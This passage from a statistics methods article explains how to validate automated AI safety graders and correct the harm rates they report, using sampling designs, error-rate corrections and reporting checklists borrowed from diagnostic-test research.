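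Lee and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen estimator as unbiased under distribution shift, unlike its competitors. This held in their simulation, where 50% of the answers in the evaluation were correct and the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Their main simulations used a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. With those error rates, the difference estimator would be 10 points too low when the calibration share was 25% and 10 points too high when it was 75%.

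Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this claim on preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points at every class balance they tried in the calibration set. Their own method, which predicts the reference label from the judge's numerical score, was off by 14 points when the share of positive items was 30% or 70% instead of the natural 51%. When the calibration and evaluation sets had the same class balance, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 points for Rogan-Gladen.

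Both tests support the claim for changes in class balance but don't cover a change of spectrum, because Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates for each true label are the same in both sets. They justify this assumption on the grounds that researchers use the same judge and prompt for both, but error rates can still change with the cases, as they can with medical tests.

Suppose the invented grader evaluates a new model that also gives harmful responses 5% of the time. A fifth of this model's harmless responses are borderline, about twice the original share. The grader would report a harm rate of 8.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old sensitivity and specificity, would reduce this to 7.3%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the new model was more harmful than the old one.

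The correction can fail badly on real data, as it does with the HarmBench classifier. In Gao's results on the HarmBench responses, the classifier had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 84%. On the GCG responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, it flagged 3.2%, and people judged 4.6% harmful. Correcting the 3.2% with the HarmBench error rates gives a harm rate of −16%. The two sets differ in more than their spectrum, but a team that borrowed its error rates from a published validation would face similar differences.

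Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could break their assumption. They propose sorting responses into groups, such as short and long, estimating the error rates separately in each, correcting each group's harm rate and then combining the results.

In the invented evaluation, this would work perfectly if some visible feature separated the 8,800 clear-cut responses from the 1,200 subtle or borderline ones. The grader flags 4.2% of the clear-cut group. With the error rates from the clear-cut calibration set, the corrected rate is (4.2% − 1%) / 0.94 = 3.4%, or 300 harmful responses. The grader flags 25% of the hard group, and with the error rates from the hard set, the corrected rate is (25% − 20%) / 0.30 = 16.7%, or 200 harmful responses. The total is 500, the true number. The same two calibration sets gave 6.1% and −44.3% when each was used alone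 to correct the rate for the whole evaluation.

The remedy requires the team to know which group every response belongs to, including the thousands that nobody has read. Responses are easy to sort by length but hard to sort by subtlety. Disagreement between several graders might be a usable substitute for subtlety, since most of the HarmBench classifier's errors on the GCG responses were on responses that the graders disagreed about. The remedy also needs many labels. With 200 in each group, the combined estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points, whereas counting the harmful responses in a random 400 would have a margin of 2.1.

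### What the correction costs in precision

A corrected rate is less certain than the raw rate appears to be, because it depends on uncertain estimates from a small calibration set. The table compares the methods for the invented evaluation, using the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Each row assumes 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
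|---|---|
| Count human labels in a random sample, ignore the grader | 3.0 |
| Difference estimator, random sample | 2.8 |
| Tuned or verdict-based estimator, random sample | 2.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 3.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 harmful and 100 harmless | 4.4 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the grader altogether. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a large random calibration set, it is always less precise than the difference estimator unless the grader is perfect. A class-balanced set is useful for estimating sensitivity, but it makes the correction worse. When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity, and half the labels in a balanced set are for harmful items, which don't help estimate it.

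Lee and colleagues propose choosing the balance between classes after a pilot with, for example, 10 items of each. For the invented grader, their rule would give about five harmless items per harmful one and reduce the margin from 4.4 points to 3.5. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate an advantage over using human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

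The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, because the formula divides by J, which is then close to zero. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the Rogan-Gladen intervals for a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity were roughly 10 times as wide as the tuned estimator's. They also used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three pairs of chatbots, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals spanned 76 to 96 percentage points on average, which barely narrows down the win rate, while those from the tuned estimator spanned 27 to 30 points.

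Many safety graders are better than that, but not all. Qwen2.5-3B, which flagged 6% of the harmful responses in Gao's comparison and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, has a J of about 0.05. An error of one percentage point in its reported rate would move the corrected rate by about 20 points. The tuned estimator avoids this problem by giving a poor grader's verdicts almost no weight, so its result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

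A grader's numerical score contains more information than its final verdict. Landesberg and Narayan compared their score-based method with Rogan-Gladen on Chatbot Arena preferences, where J averaged 0.41, and their method's intervals were about a ninth as wide. The calibration and test sets matched in this comparison, which is the condition under which their method does best.

### Using one calibration set for several models

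If a grader's error rates were the same for every model, a team could reuse one labeled calibration set indefinitely. Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using the Rogan-Gladen correction on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, given as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

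| Method | Biology (95% interval) | Maths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, one set per model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

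In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but the judge made it look worse, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both models' rates and divides both by the same J, so it widens the gap between them but cannot reverse their order. Dividing the gap of −0.127 by 0.382, the judge's J on Qwen's biology answers, gives −0.33. On Gemma's answers, J was only 0.094, meaning the judge barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

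Using separate calibration sets removed the confident wrong answer, but no method did well in biology. The Rogan-Gladen interval was more than one point wide on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tuned estimator got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size threefold.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration set, but sharing one can be unsafe even when the interval for the difference includes zero. In maths, that interval ran from −0.253 to +0.016, and the shared correction still wrongly showed Qwen ahead.

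In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier reported attack success rates of 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while people found 4.2% and 5.0%. Correcting both models' rates with a single sensitivity and specificity, estimated from all 1,040 responses, gives 6.9% and 2.4%. The corrected average matches the human average, but the correction widens the gap between the models and still gives Llama-2 the higher rate, whereas people found a higher rate on Llama-3.

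Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for whether a calibration can be reused. For each new model, a team labels a small random sample of responses (the suggested size is 50 to 200) and checks whether these reference labels differ on average from the old calibration's predictions. If they do, the team should either recalibrate for that model or not report an absolute score.

They tried the test on five configurations of Llama models answering almost 5,000 prompts. A calibration learned on the base configuration passed for a repeat run, a larger model and a changed prompt. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows only whether a cheap judge kept agreeing with an expensive one. It didn't test whether either agreed with people. In a separate test on programming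 tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own solutions by 6.5 percentage points.

A test of this size would miss many important changes in a harm rate. For the invented grader, the average difference between label and prediction would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points with 200 labels and 4.6 points with 50. A new model with a true harm rate of 7% would usually pass if the calibration predicted 5%. Because the test checks only the average, it can also miss errors that cancel, such as overrating one kind of harm and underrating another.

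### Significance tests on graded results

Researchers who want to know whether two models differ at all can use a significance test to check whether the gap between them is larger than chance would explain. When no real difference exists, the test should wrongly find one 5% of the time at the usual threshold. But the test assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, so it accounts for chance but not for a grader that is stricter with one model than the other.

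The two invented models both have a true harm rate of 5%, but the grader reports 6.7% for one and 8.4% for the other. With 10,000 responses each, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it would be highly significant on any standard test. Grading more responses would only make it look more certain that the models differ.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many such comparisons to test a software package called evalstats. With yes-or-no labels, a judge whose kappa with people was 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on a common verbal scale, still produced false findings about 37% of the time. Higher kappas reduced the risk but did not remove it. For five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random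 error.

This could mislead a careful researcher. Arawjo took 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had given similar scores across the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a random 30 essays per topic. A test on the models' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of the labelled essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5.0% of the time.

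The corrected tests rely on people labelling a random sample. Arawjo also simulated non-random labelling to represent people who label only suspicious or borderline items. These simulations used continuous scores and five-point ratings, not yes-or-no labels.

| Tests, at a 5% threshold | Average false findings, by type of test | Worst single scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, random labels | 4.4–5.3% | 12.5% |
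| Corrected, non-random labels | 4.7–6.3% | 59.0% |

Without correction, the tests averaged 15–17% false findings, so correcting still helped on average when the labels were not random. In the worst scenario, though, the corrected tests gave a false finding more than half the time. These averages are also less reassuring for a harm rate than for a comparison between two models. When people select items in the same way for both models, some of the resulting bias may cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. A single model's harm rate involves no such subtraction, which is why the partly labelled set in the invented evaluation gave −3.6%.

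A small calibration set may contain no grader errors, even if it is chosen at random. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model and treats 15 as the minimum. The invented grader is right on 96% of responses, so it has about a 29% chance of agreeing with people on all 30 randomly chosen responses. The difference estimator would then make no correction, and its interval would be calculated as if the grader were perfect. Until the software guards against this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each model's labelled set, one false alarm and one miss, which leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

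## Study designs that give an unbiased estimate

A validation set can support an unbiased estimate if it is a probability sample, meaning that every response in the evaluation had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The set can contain a much higher share of suspicious or difficult responses than the evaluation does, because weighting corrects for the oversampling. "Unbiased" means that estimates from many samples would average out to roughly the true value, but an estimate from one small sample can still be far from it.

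### A simple random sample

The simplest design is to draw a random sample of the responses that the grader labelled in the evaluation itself. The sample needs no weights, and one set of labels is enough to estimate the harm rate, accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, precision and kappa.

Estimating the invented grader's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 1,360 random labels, enough to include about 68 harmful responses. Estimating the harm rate takes far fewer, since 200 labels give a margin of 3.0 points.

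Using the grader's verdicts on the unlabelled responses reduces the number of labels needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning this:

N / n* = 1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π) / π

Here N is the number of responses with verdicts, n* is the number of human labels needed without a grader, π is the share of responses that people label, and R² is the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. For the invented grader R² is 0.42, so 118 random labels plus 10,000 verdicts are as good as 200 labels alone. More verdicts would hardly help, because the number of labels needed cannot fall below n* × (1 − R²), or 117. Although this grader is 96% accurate, it saves only about 40% of the human labeling.

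### A sample stratified by verdict or score

In a stratified sample, a team sorts the responses into groups and draws at random within each group. The grader's verdict is a convenient way to sort them because it is known for every response. If group h has N_h of the N responses, people label n_h of them, and a share p_h of those turn out to be harmful, then

weight of each labelled response = N_h / n_h

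harm rate = sum over groups of (N_h / N) × p_h

variance = sum over groups of (N_h / N)² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

If people label a large share of a group, the variance is smaller. Multiplying that group's term by 1 − n_h / N_h accounts for this. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The most efficient split gives each group labels in proportion to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so large or mixed groups get more labels. With 200 labels, the invented evaluation would have these margins of error for the harm rate.

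| Flagged responses labelled | Unflagged responses labelled | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 187 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 151 | 1.9 |

Sensitivity benefits less. Its estimate is the weighted number of correct flags divided by the weighted number of harmful responses, and its variance is approximately

s²(1 − s)² × [(1 − precision) / (flagged labels × precision) + (1 − m) / (unflagged labels × m)]

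where s is the sensitivity and m is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. For the invented grader, the first fraction is 0.74 divided by the number of flagged labels, and the second is 80 divided by the number of unflagged labels. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the unflagged responses. Even with the best split, a margin of 10 points takes about 1,160 labels, only 15% fewer than random sampling.

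*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the weights can matter. It tested whether language models use workplace software tools to carry out unethical requests. The grader, o4-mini, sorted tool-using responses into four categories, two of which counted as harmful. One author labelled 83 responses from across the four categories without knowing which model had produced them. The published counts imply very different results for these 83 responses than for all 16,822 in the evaluation.

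| Statistic | 83 labelled responses | Weighted to 16,822 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99.8% |
| Specificity | 84% | 29% |
| Precision | 84% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.40 |

The unweighted figures slightly understate the grader's ability to find harmful actions and greatly overstate its ability to recognise harmless ones. Bonás and colleagues did weight the harm rate. The grader labelled 94.8% of these responses harmful, while the weighted human labels give 82.5%, with an interval from 69.4% to 92.9%.

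The interval is wide because one category contained 86% of the responses but received only 24 of the 83 labels. The author rejected the grader's verdict on three of those 24, and each rejection represents about 600 responses. With one rejection instead of three, the weighted specificity would have been 49%. Giving that category 73 of the 83 labels would have cut the harm rate's margin of error from about 12 percentage points to about 7.

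Items can be divided into finer groups by numerical score than by verdict. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. Its validation sample oversampled reports with scores between 0.30 and 0.95, where the model was less certain, and included 100 reports from above that range and 25 from below it. Twenty-five labels is very few for a low-scoring group, which may be huge. If none of the 25 were positive, the true share of positives in that group could still be as high as 11%.

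Avoiding a very bad split of human labels between groups of responses can matter more than finding the best one. Kim describes two equal groups, where the grader predicts human labels well in one (R² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (R² = 0.3). The best split needs 94 human labels, while one that heavily favours the group where the grader is already reliable needs 195. Kim's formula implies that sampling both groups at the same rate would need 101, only seven more than the best split.

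### Extra labels where two graders disagree

A second automated grader can help find responses that the first may have graded wrongly. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used this design in studying how compressing language models affects their answers to financial questions. DeepSeek graded the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 regraded 3,000 of them without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. One author, who saw neither grader's verdicts, then labelled all 252 answers on which the graders disagreed and a sample of 252 on which they agreed.

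| Group | Answers | Labelled | Weight | Author agreed with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders agree | 2,748 | 252 | 10.9 | about 94% |
| Graders disagree | 252 | 252 | 1 | about 58% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the published results. When the groups are weighted by size, DeepSeek agreed with the author on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. Without weights, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 76%, because half the labelled answers were disputed.

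Labelling some of the items on which the two graders agreed was essential. The author rejected about 6% of these shared verdicts, which account for more than half of DeepSeek's errors. Discrepant resolution, which rechecks only the disagreements, would have put DeepSeek's accuracy at 96.5%.

Ye and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between DeepSeek and the author, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The two graders agreed on 91.6% of answers with a kappa of 0.76, so about three-quarters of the verdicts must have had the same label. With that split, 91.4% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75 rather than 0.83. Ye and colleagues may have weighted the two statistics differently.

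This design is best for choosing between graders, because only the disagreements affect the 1.4-point gap, and the author labelled every disagreement. The margin of error for DeepSeek's overall agreement is about 2.5 points, slightly wider than the 2.2 points from labelling 504 random answers.

DeepSeek and Claude also gave different scores despite similar accuracy. When DeepSeek disagreed with the author, it tended to reject answers that the author had accepted, while Claude's disagreements tended to go the other way. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the compressed models' scores by 4 to 15 points.

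This design is useful for validating a safety grader mainly because it helps find misses. Suppose a second grader flags each kind of response at the same rate as the invented grader, but its errors are independent of the first grader's.

| Group | Responses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag | 362 | 321 |
| Only the first flags | 308 | 64 |
| Only the second flags | 308 | 64 |
| Neither flags | 9,022 | 51 |

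Of the first grader's 115 misses, 64 are among the 308 responses that only the second grader flagged. Labelling all 308 would find those 64, while labelling 308 random unflagged responses would find about four. The other 51 misses are in the group that neither grader flagged, so people still have to sample that group.

| Design | Margin for the harm rate with 200 labels | Labels needed to estimate sensitivity within 10 points |
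|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the grader | 3.0 points | 1,360 |
| Stratified by one grader's verdict | 1.9 points | 1,160 |
| Stratified by both graders' verdicts | 1.4 points | 690 |

The stratified rows are optimistic because they assume the best possible split, which a team could only approximate from a pilot. The 690 labels would also include only about three misses from the group that neither grader flagged, and the variance formula is unreliable with so few. A second grader that made more of the same mistakes as the first would save fewer labels.

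### Sampling by a risk score

Instead of sorting responses into groups, a team can give each one its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

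views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. It affects only the chance of selection and never the label, and the constant ensures that items with very low scores can still enter the sample. In a grader evaluation every response counts once, so "views" drops out. With a weight w equal to 1 / chance of selection, and each label counted as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless,

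harm rate = sum of (w × label) / sum of w

variance ≈ sum of w² × (label − harm rate)² / (sum of w)²

In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues tested the method's precision in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%. Less accurate scores widened the intervals by up to 63% but introduced no noticeable bias.

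Relying too heavily on the score to select items makes the estimate less precise. When the score was raised to the fourth power in the simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. In the invented evaluation, a harmful response with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would count as 1,000 harmful responses, twice the actual number.

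Dobi and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / sum of w², which falls when weights are very uneven. It is only a rough guide. The effective sample size is 114 for a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses from the invented evaluation, although that sample estimates the harm rate more precisely than 200 random responses do. The number of harmful responses in the sample is also worth checking.

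Unbiased sampling does not remove labelling errors. A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and people check only some of its labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the apparent violations false. They therefore estimate the model's error rates on a subsample from the same probability design, because a convenience sample could give the wrong rates. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the errors are large enough to matter.

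### How many labels it takes to rule out misses

In the invented evaluation, 1.2% of unflagged responses are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain about four harmful ones. If people labelled that sample and all the flagged responses, and found four misses, they would estimate the grader's sensitivity at 76%, but it could plausibly be as low as 58%.

Finding no misses is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study the same problem in filters that select documents for review. If a random sample of n unflagged items contains nothing relevant, the largest share that could plausibly be relevant, with 95% confidence, is

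1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3 / n. The table applies it to the invented grader's 385 correct flags and 9,330 unflagged responses.

| Unflagged responses labelled, none harmful | Largest plausible share harmful | Largest plausible number of misses | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 275 | 58% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 93 | 81% |
| 650 | 0.5% | 43 | 90% |
| 1,400 | 0.2% | 20 | 95% |

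A 95% bound can still be wrong. The true sensitivity is 77%, but a sample of 300 has about a 1 in 40 chance of containing no misses. If that happened, the team would wrongly conclude that the sensitivity is at least 81%.

For very rare harms, the same number of labels gives almost no information about sensitivity. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the grader flags eight of them along with 100 harmless ones. If 300 random unflagged responses are all harmless, the rest could still include 98 harmful ones, and the sensitivity could be as low as 8%. To show that it is at least 50%, the team would have to label about 2,800 unflagged responses and find that all of them are harmless. About half the time, a sample that large would include at least one of the two harmful responses the grader missed, and the team would then need even more labels.

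Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m or more misses among N unflagged items takes a number of labels roughly proportional to N / m, even if the auditor labels every flagged item and uses earlier results to choose each new one. A second grader or a risk score can make an estimate more precise when misses tend to have high scores. But auditors cannot guarantee that low-scoring responses contain few misses unless people also read many of those responses.

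The proof assumes perfect labels, and even small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate. If a person wrongly calls 1% of harmless responses harmful, a sample of 300 unflagged responses will appear to contain about seven misses instead of the four real ones. The estimated sensitivity would then fall to about 65%, making the grader look much worse than it is. A second person should therefore check the apparent misses and a random selection of the other labels.

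Showing that a grader is bad can take much less work. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that every confirmed miss lowers the highest sensitivity a grader could have, however people found the miss. The invented grader has 385 correct flags, so 21 confirmed misses would show that its sensitivity is below 95%. The misses could come from user complaints, a search for suspicious phrases or any other non-random source. Finding few misses this way would not show that the grader is good, because people may not have looked in the right places.

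### A two-gate set as an early screen

When a harm is extremely rare, a random sample with enough cases may be too large to collect. *A directly comparative two-gate case–control diagnostic accuracy study* (Ukoumunne, Hyde and colleagues, 2017) compared two hearing tests for children starting school. Only about 0.5% of these children have a hearing impairment, so finding 80 impaired children in a single group would have meant recruiting 16,000. The researchers instead recruited 75 children from hearing clinics and 240 from schools.

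| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tone screen | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| HearCheck | 89.0% | 86.5% |

Ukoumunne and colleagues acknowledge that the design may exaggerate the accuracy of both tests. The severity of the impairments probably matters, since those that one or both tests missed were milder on average than those that both detected. The researchers argue that the comparison between the tests is more reliable, because the same children took both. In a later abstract in Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2017), *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, members of the team wanted to keep the design as an option but advised caution about the exact size of the difference between the tests.

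If two graders both catch 95% of blatant harms, but one catches 80% of subtle harms and the other 50%, a validation set containing only blatant harms would show no difference between them.

A safety team could build a two-gate set by writing harmful responses or collecting them from a model without safety training. When harm is very rare, the team can use random responses from the real evaluation as the harmless examples, because nearly all of them are harmless. The specificity is then close to unbiased, and only the sensitivity depends on artificial examples. The team can use such a set to rule out a grader that misses obvious harms or raises too many false alarms, but not to estimate what share of real harms a grader would catch.

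*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, uses results from balanced sets to calculate cautious estimates of precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lower limit of the interval for sensitivity and the upper limit for the false positive rate. For the invented grader's balanced set of 200, this would give a lower bound of 30% for precision at a 5% base rate, where the true figure is 57%. The method allows for chance but not for unrepresentative items, so an easy set could still give a bound that is too high.

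### Rules that protect any design

Labellers should not know the grader's verdict, which model wrote the response or why the response is in the sample. The responses should be in random order, because labellers could infer the verdict if all the oversampled flagged responses came first. For *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of whether models can describe their own hidden behaviours, the researchers also wrote the labelling guidelines before labelling began, which prevented them from adjusting the definition of a correct label after seeing the disagreements.

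The grader's model, prompt and cutoff must be final before anyone looks at the validation labels. Suppose a team tests 10 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 87%, on the same 200 labelled responses and keeps the one that scores best. If the prompts' errors were independent, that prompt would appear to be about 91% accurate. Different prompts usually share many errors, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it.

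Tuning a grader requires labels that are kept out of its final test. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which developed a grader for psychological risks in conversations, used 70% of its human-labelled responses to choose cutoffs and kept the other 30% for the final test. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that if a grader fails its final test and the team improves it, the next test needs fresh labels. Even knowing that the first version failed gives the team information about the old labels.

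A new model or attack also needs a new sample, because it can change the mix of responses and the grader's error rates. Bonás and colleagues had human labels only for Portuguese responses but applied the resulting error rates to five languages, and they acknowledge that the rates may not transfer. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 15 responses from each of nine models for every score the grader produced. Equal numbers prevent one model from dominating the check, but 15 responses are too few to measure the grader's accuracy on a single model. If the grader were 90% accurate, the margin of error would be about 15 points.

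Subgroup results can show failures that are not visible in an average. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a grader decided whether a model had correctly described its hidden behaviour. Six raters, two of them AI models, voted on a small sample of the grader's verdicts. On positive verdicts, 25 of 28 votes agreed with the grader when the behaviour was switching to French, but only 3 of 29 did when it was using cooperative phrases. Correcting the results separately for each behaviour reversed the order of two training methods in one of seven cases, but this is weak evidence because each correction used only about seven responses per verdict for each method. Teams that want to compare subgroups should choose them before sampling and label enough items in each for a separate estimate.

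## Reporting standards for grader validation

A well-chosen validation set is useful to readers only if the paper explains how the researchers chose it. Medical journals had the same problem with diagnostic tests, and researchers have written several reporting standards since 2003 to address it. Most of the requirements apply to safety graders with little change.

### What the clinical standards ask for

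The best-known reporting standard is the STARD checklist (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). The first version, from 2003, had 25 items, and the 2015 version has 30. Bossuyt and colleagues chose items that help readers judge the risk of bias and whether the results apply to other patients. Papers should state who was eligible and whether the participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series. They should also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and what other conditions were present in those who did not. For a grader, this corresponds to reporting the range of harmful and harmless responses.

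*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extended the list to AI systems that diagnose patients. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 items, which include listing exclusions in the order researchers applied them, describing the background of the people who labelled the data, and reporting whether the distribution of disease in the dataset matches the one expected among the people who will take the test. A balanced validation set usually doesn't match its target population in this way, but readers may be able to adjust for the mismatch if the paper reports it.

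STARD covers what a paper reports, while QUADAS-2 helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. *Metabolomics for predicting hyperglycemia in pregnancy*, a review protocol, lists QUADAS-2's four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. For patient selection, reviewers check whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and avoided inappropriate exclusions. The QUADAS-C extension adds questions for studies that compare tests. *Detection of oral potentially malignant disorders and oral cancer with white light*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting mouth cancer, used this extension. The same questions would suit a study that compares several graders.

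A paper can follow the STARD reporting standards closely and still have a high risk of bias under QUADAS-2. *A Coin Flip for Safety* states clearly that people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged. A reviewer assessing the grader's sensitivity would still have to rate the study at high risk of bias on flow and timing.

A separate standard covers studies of agreement between raters, which need not treat either rater as correct. In *Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) were proposed*, Kottner, Audigé and colleagues found that such studies often give incomplete information about how they selected their samples. Their 2011 guidelines list 15 items to report, including descriptions of the subject and rater populations. For a safety grader, these are the responses and the people who label them. If only the grader's developers labelled the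 responses, readers know little about how well the grader would agree with anyone else.

*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* applied the GRRAS reporting guidelines to a set of biopsy slides. It warns that picking only high-quality cases, or cases from unusual clinics, can bias a test set. It also proposes extending the guidelines so that researchers describe the database they selected cases from and the quality of its data.

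### The same items for a safety grader

Suppose researchers validate the invented grader on 500 responses. The table restates the reporting items most relevant to that study and gives an unclear and a clear example sentence for each. Item numbers refer to STARD 2015 unless marked otherwise.

| Item | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility (6) | "We used responses from our evaluation." | "All 10,200 responses were eligible except the 200 for which the grader returned no verdict." |
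| Sampling (9) | "We labelled a diverse sample of 500 responses." | "We drew 100 of the 670 flagged responses and 400 of the 9,330 others at random." |
| Labellers (STARD-AI 12) | "Experts labelled the responses." | "Two authors labelled every response separately. Neither had worked on the grader." |
| Blinding (13b) | "Experts verified the grader's labels." | "Labellers saw each request and response, in random order, but not the grader's verdict or the model's name." |
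| Indeterminate results (15) | "We removed unclear responses." | "Labellers could not decide on 10 responses, 4 flagged and 6 unflagged. We left these out of the main figures." |
| Spectrum (21) | "The responses cover many kinds of harm." | "Labellers called 42 of the 60 harmful responses blatant and 18 subtle." |
| Two-by-two table (23) | "The grader agreed with people on 91% of responses." | "People judged 55 of 96 flagged responses harmful, and 5 of 394 unflagged ones." |

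STARD also requires a diagram of how participants moved through the study. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* explains that the diagram should show how many patients remained at each stage, whom the researchers excluded and why, and how the test results were distributed. A grader validation can give the same information in a short table.

| Stage | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
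|---|---|---|---|
| Responses produced | | | 10,200 |
| No usable verdict | | | 200 |
| Graded | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |
| Drawn at random for labelling | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Labellers could not decide | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Analysed | 96 | 394 | 490 |
| Judged harmful | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Judged harmless | 41 | 389 | 430 |

The row for graded responses is easy to leave out, but it greatly changes the estimates. From the last two rows alone, a reader would calculate a sensitivity of 55 / 60 = 92% and a specificity of 389 / 430 = 90%. With totals of 670 flagged and 9,330 unflagged responses, each analysed flagged response represents about 7 responses and each analysed unflagged one about 24. Weighting by these numbers gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 97%, close to the true values of 77% and 97%. The margin of error for the sensitivity is about 16 points because the estimate depends on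 only five misses.

Although there are only 10 undecided responses, they could also change the estimated sensitivity substantially. It would fall to 59% if the six unflagged ones were harmful and the four flagged ones harmless, and it would be 77% in the opposite case. A reader can calculate this range only if the paper reports how many of the undecided responses the grader flagged.

### Whether reporting standards change practice

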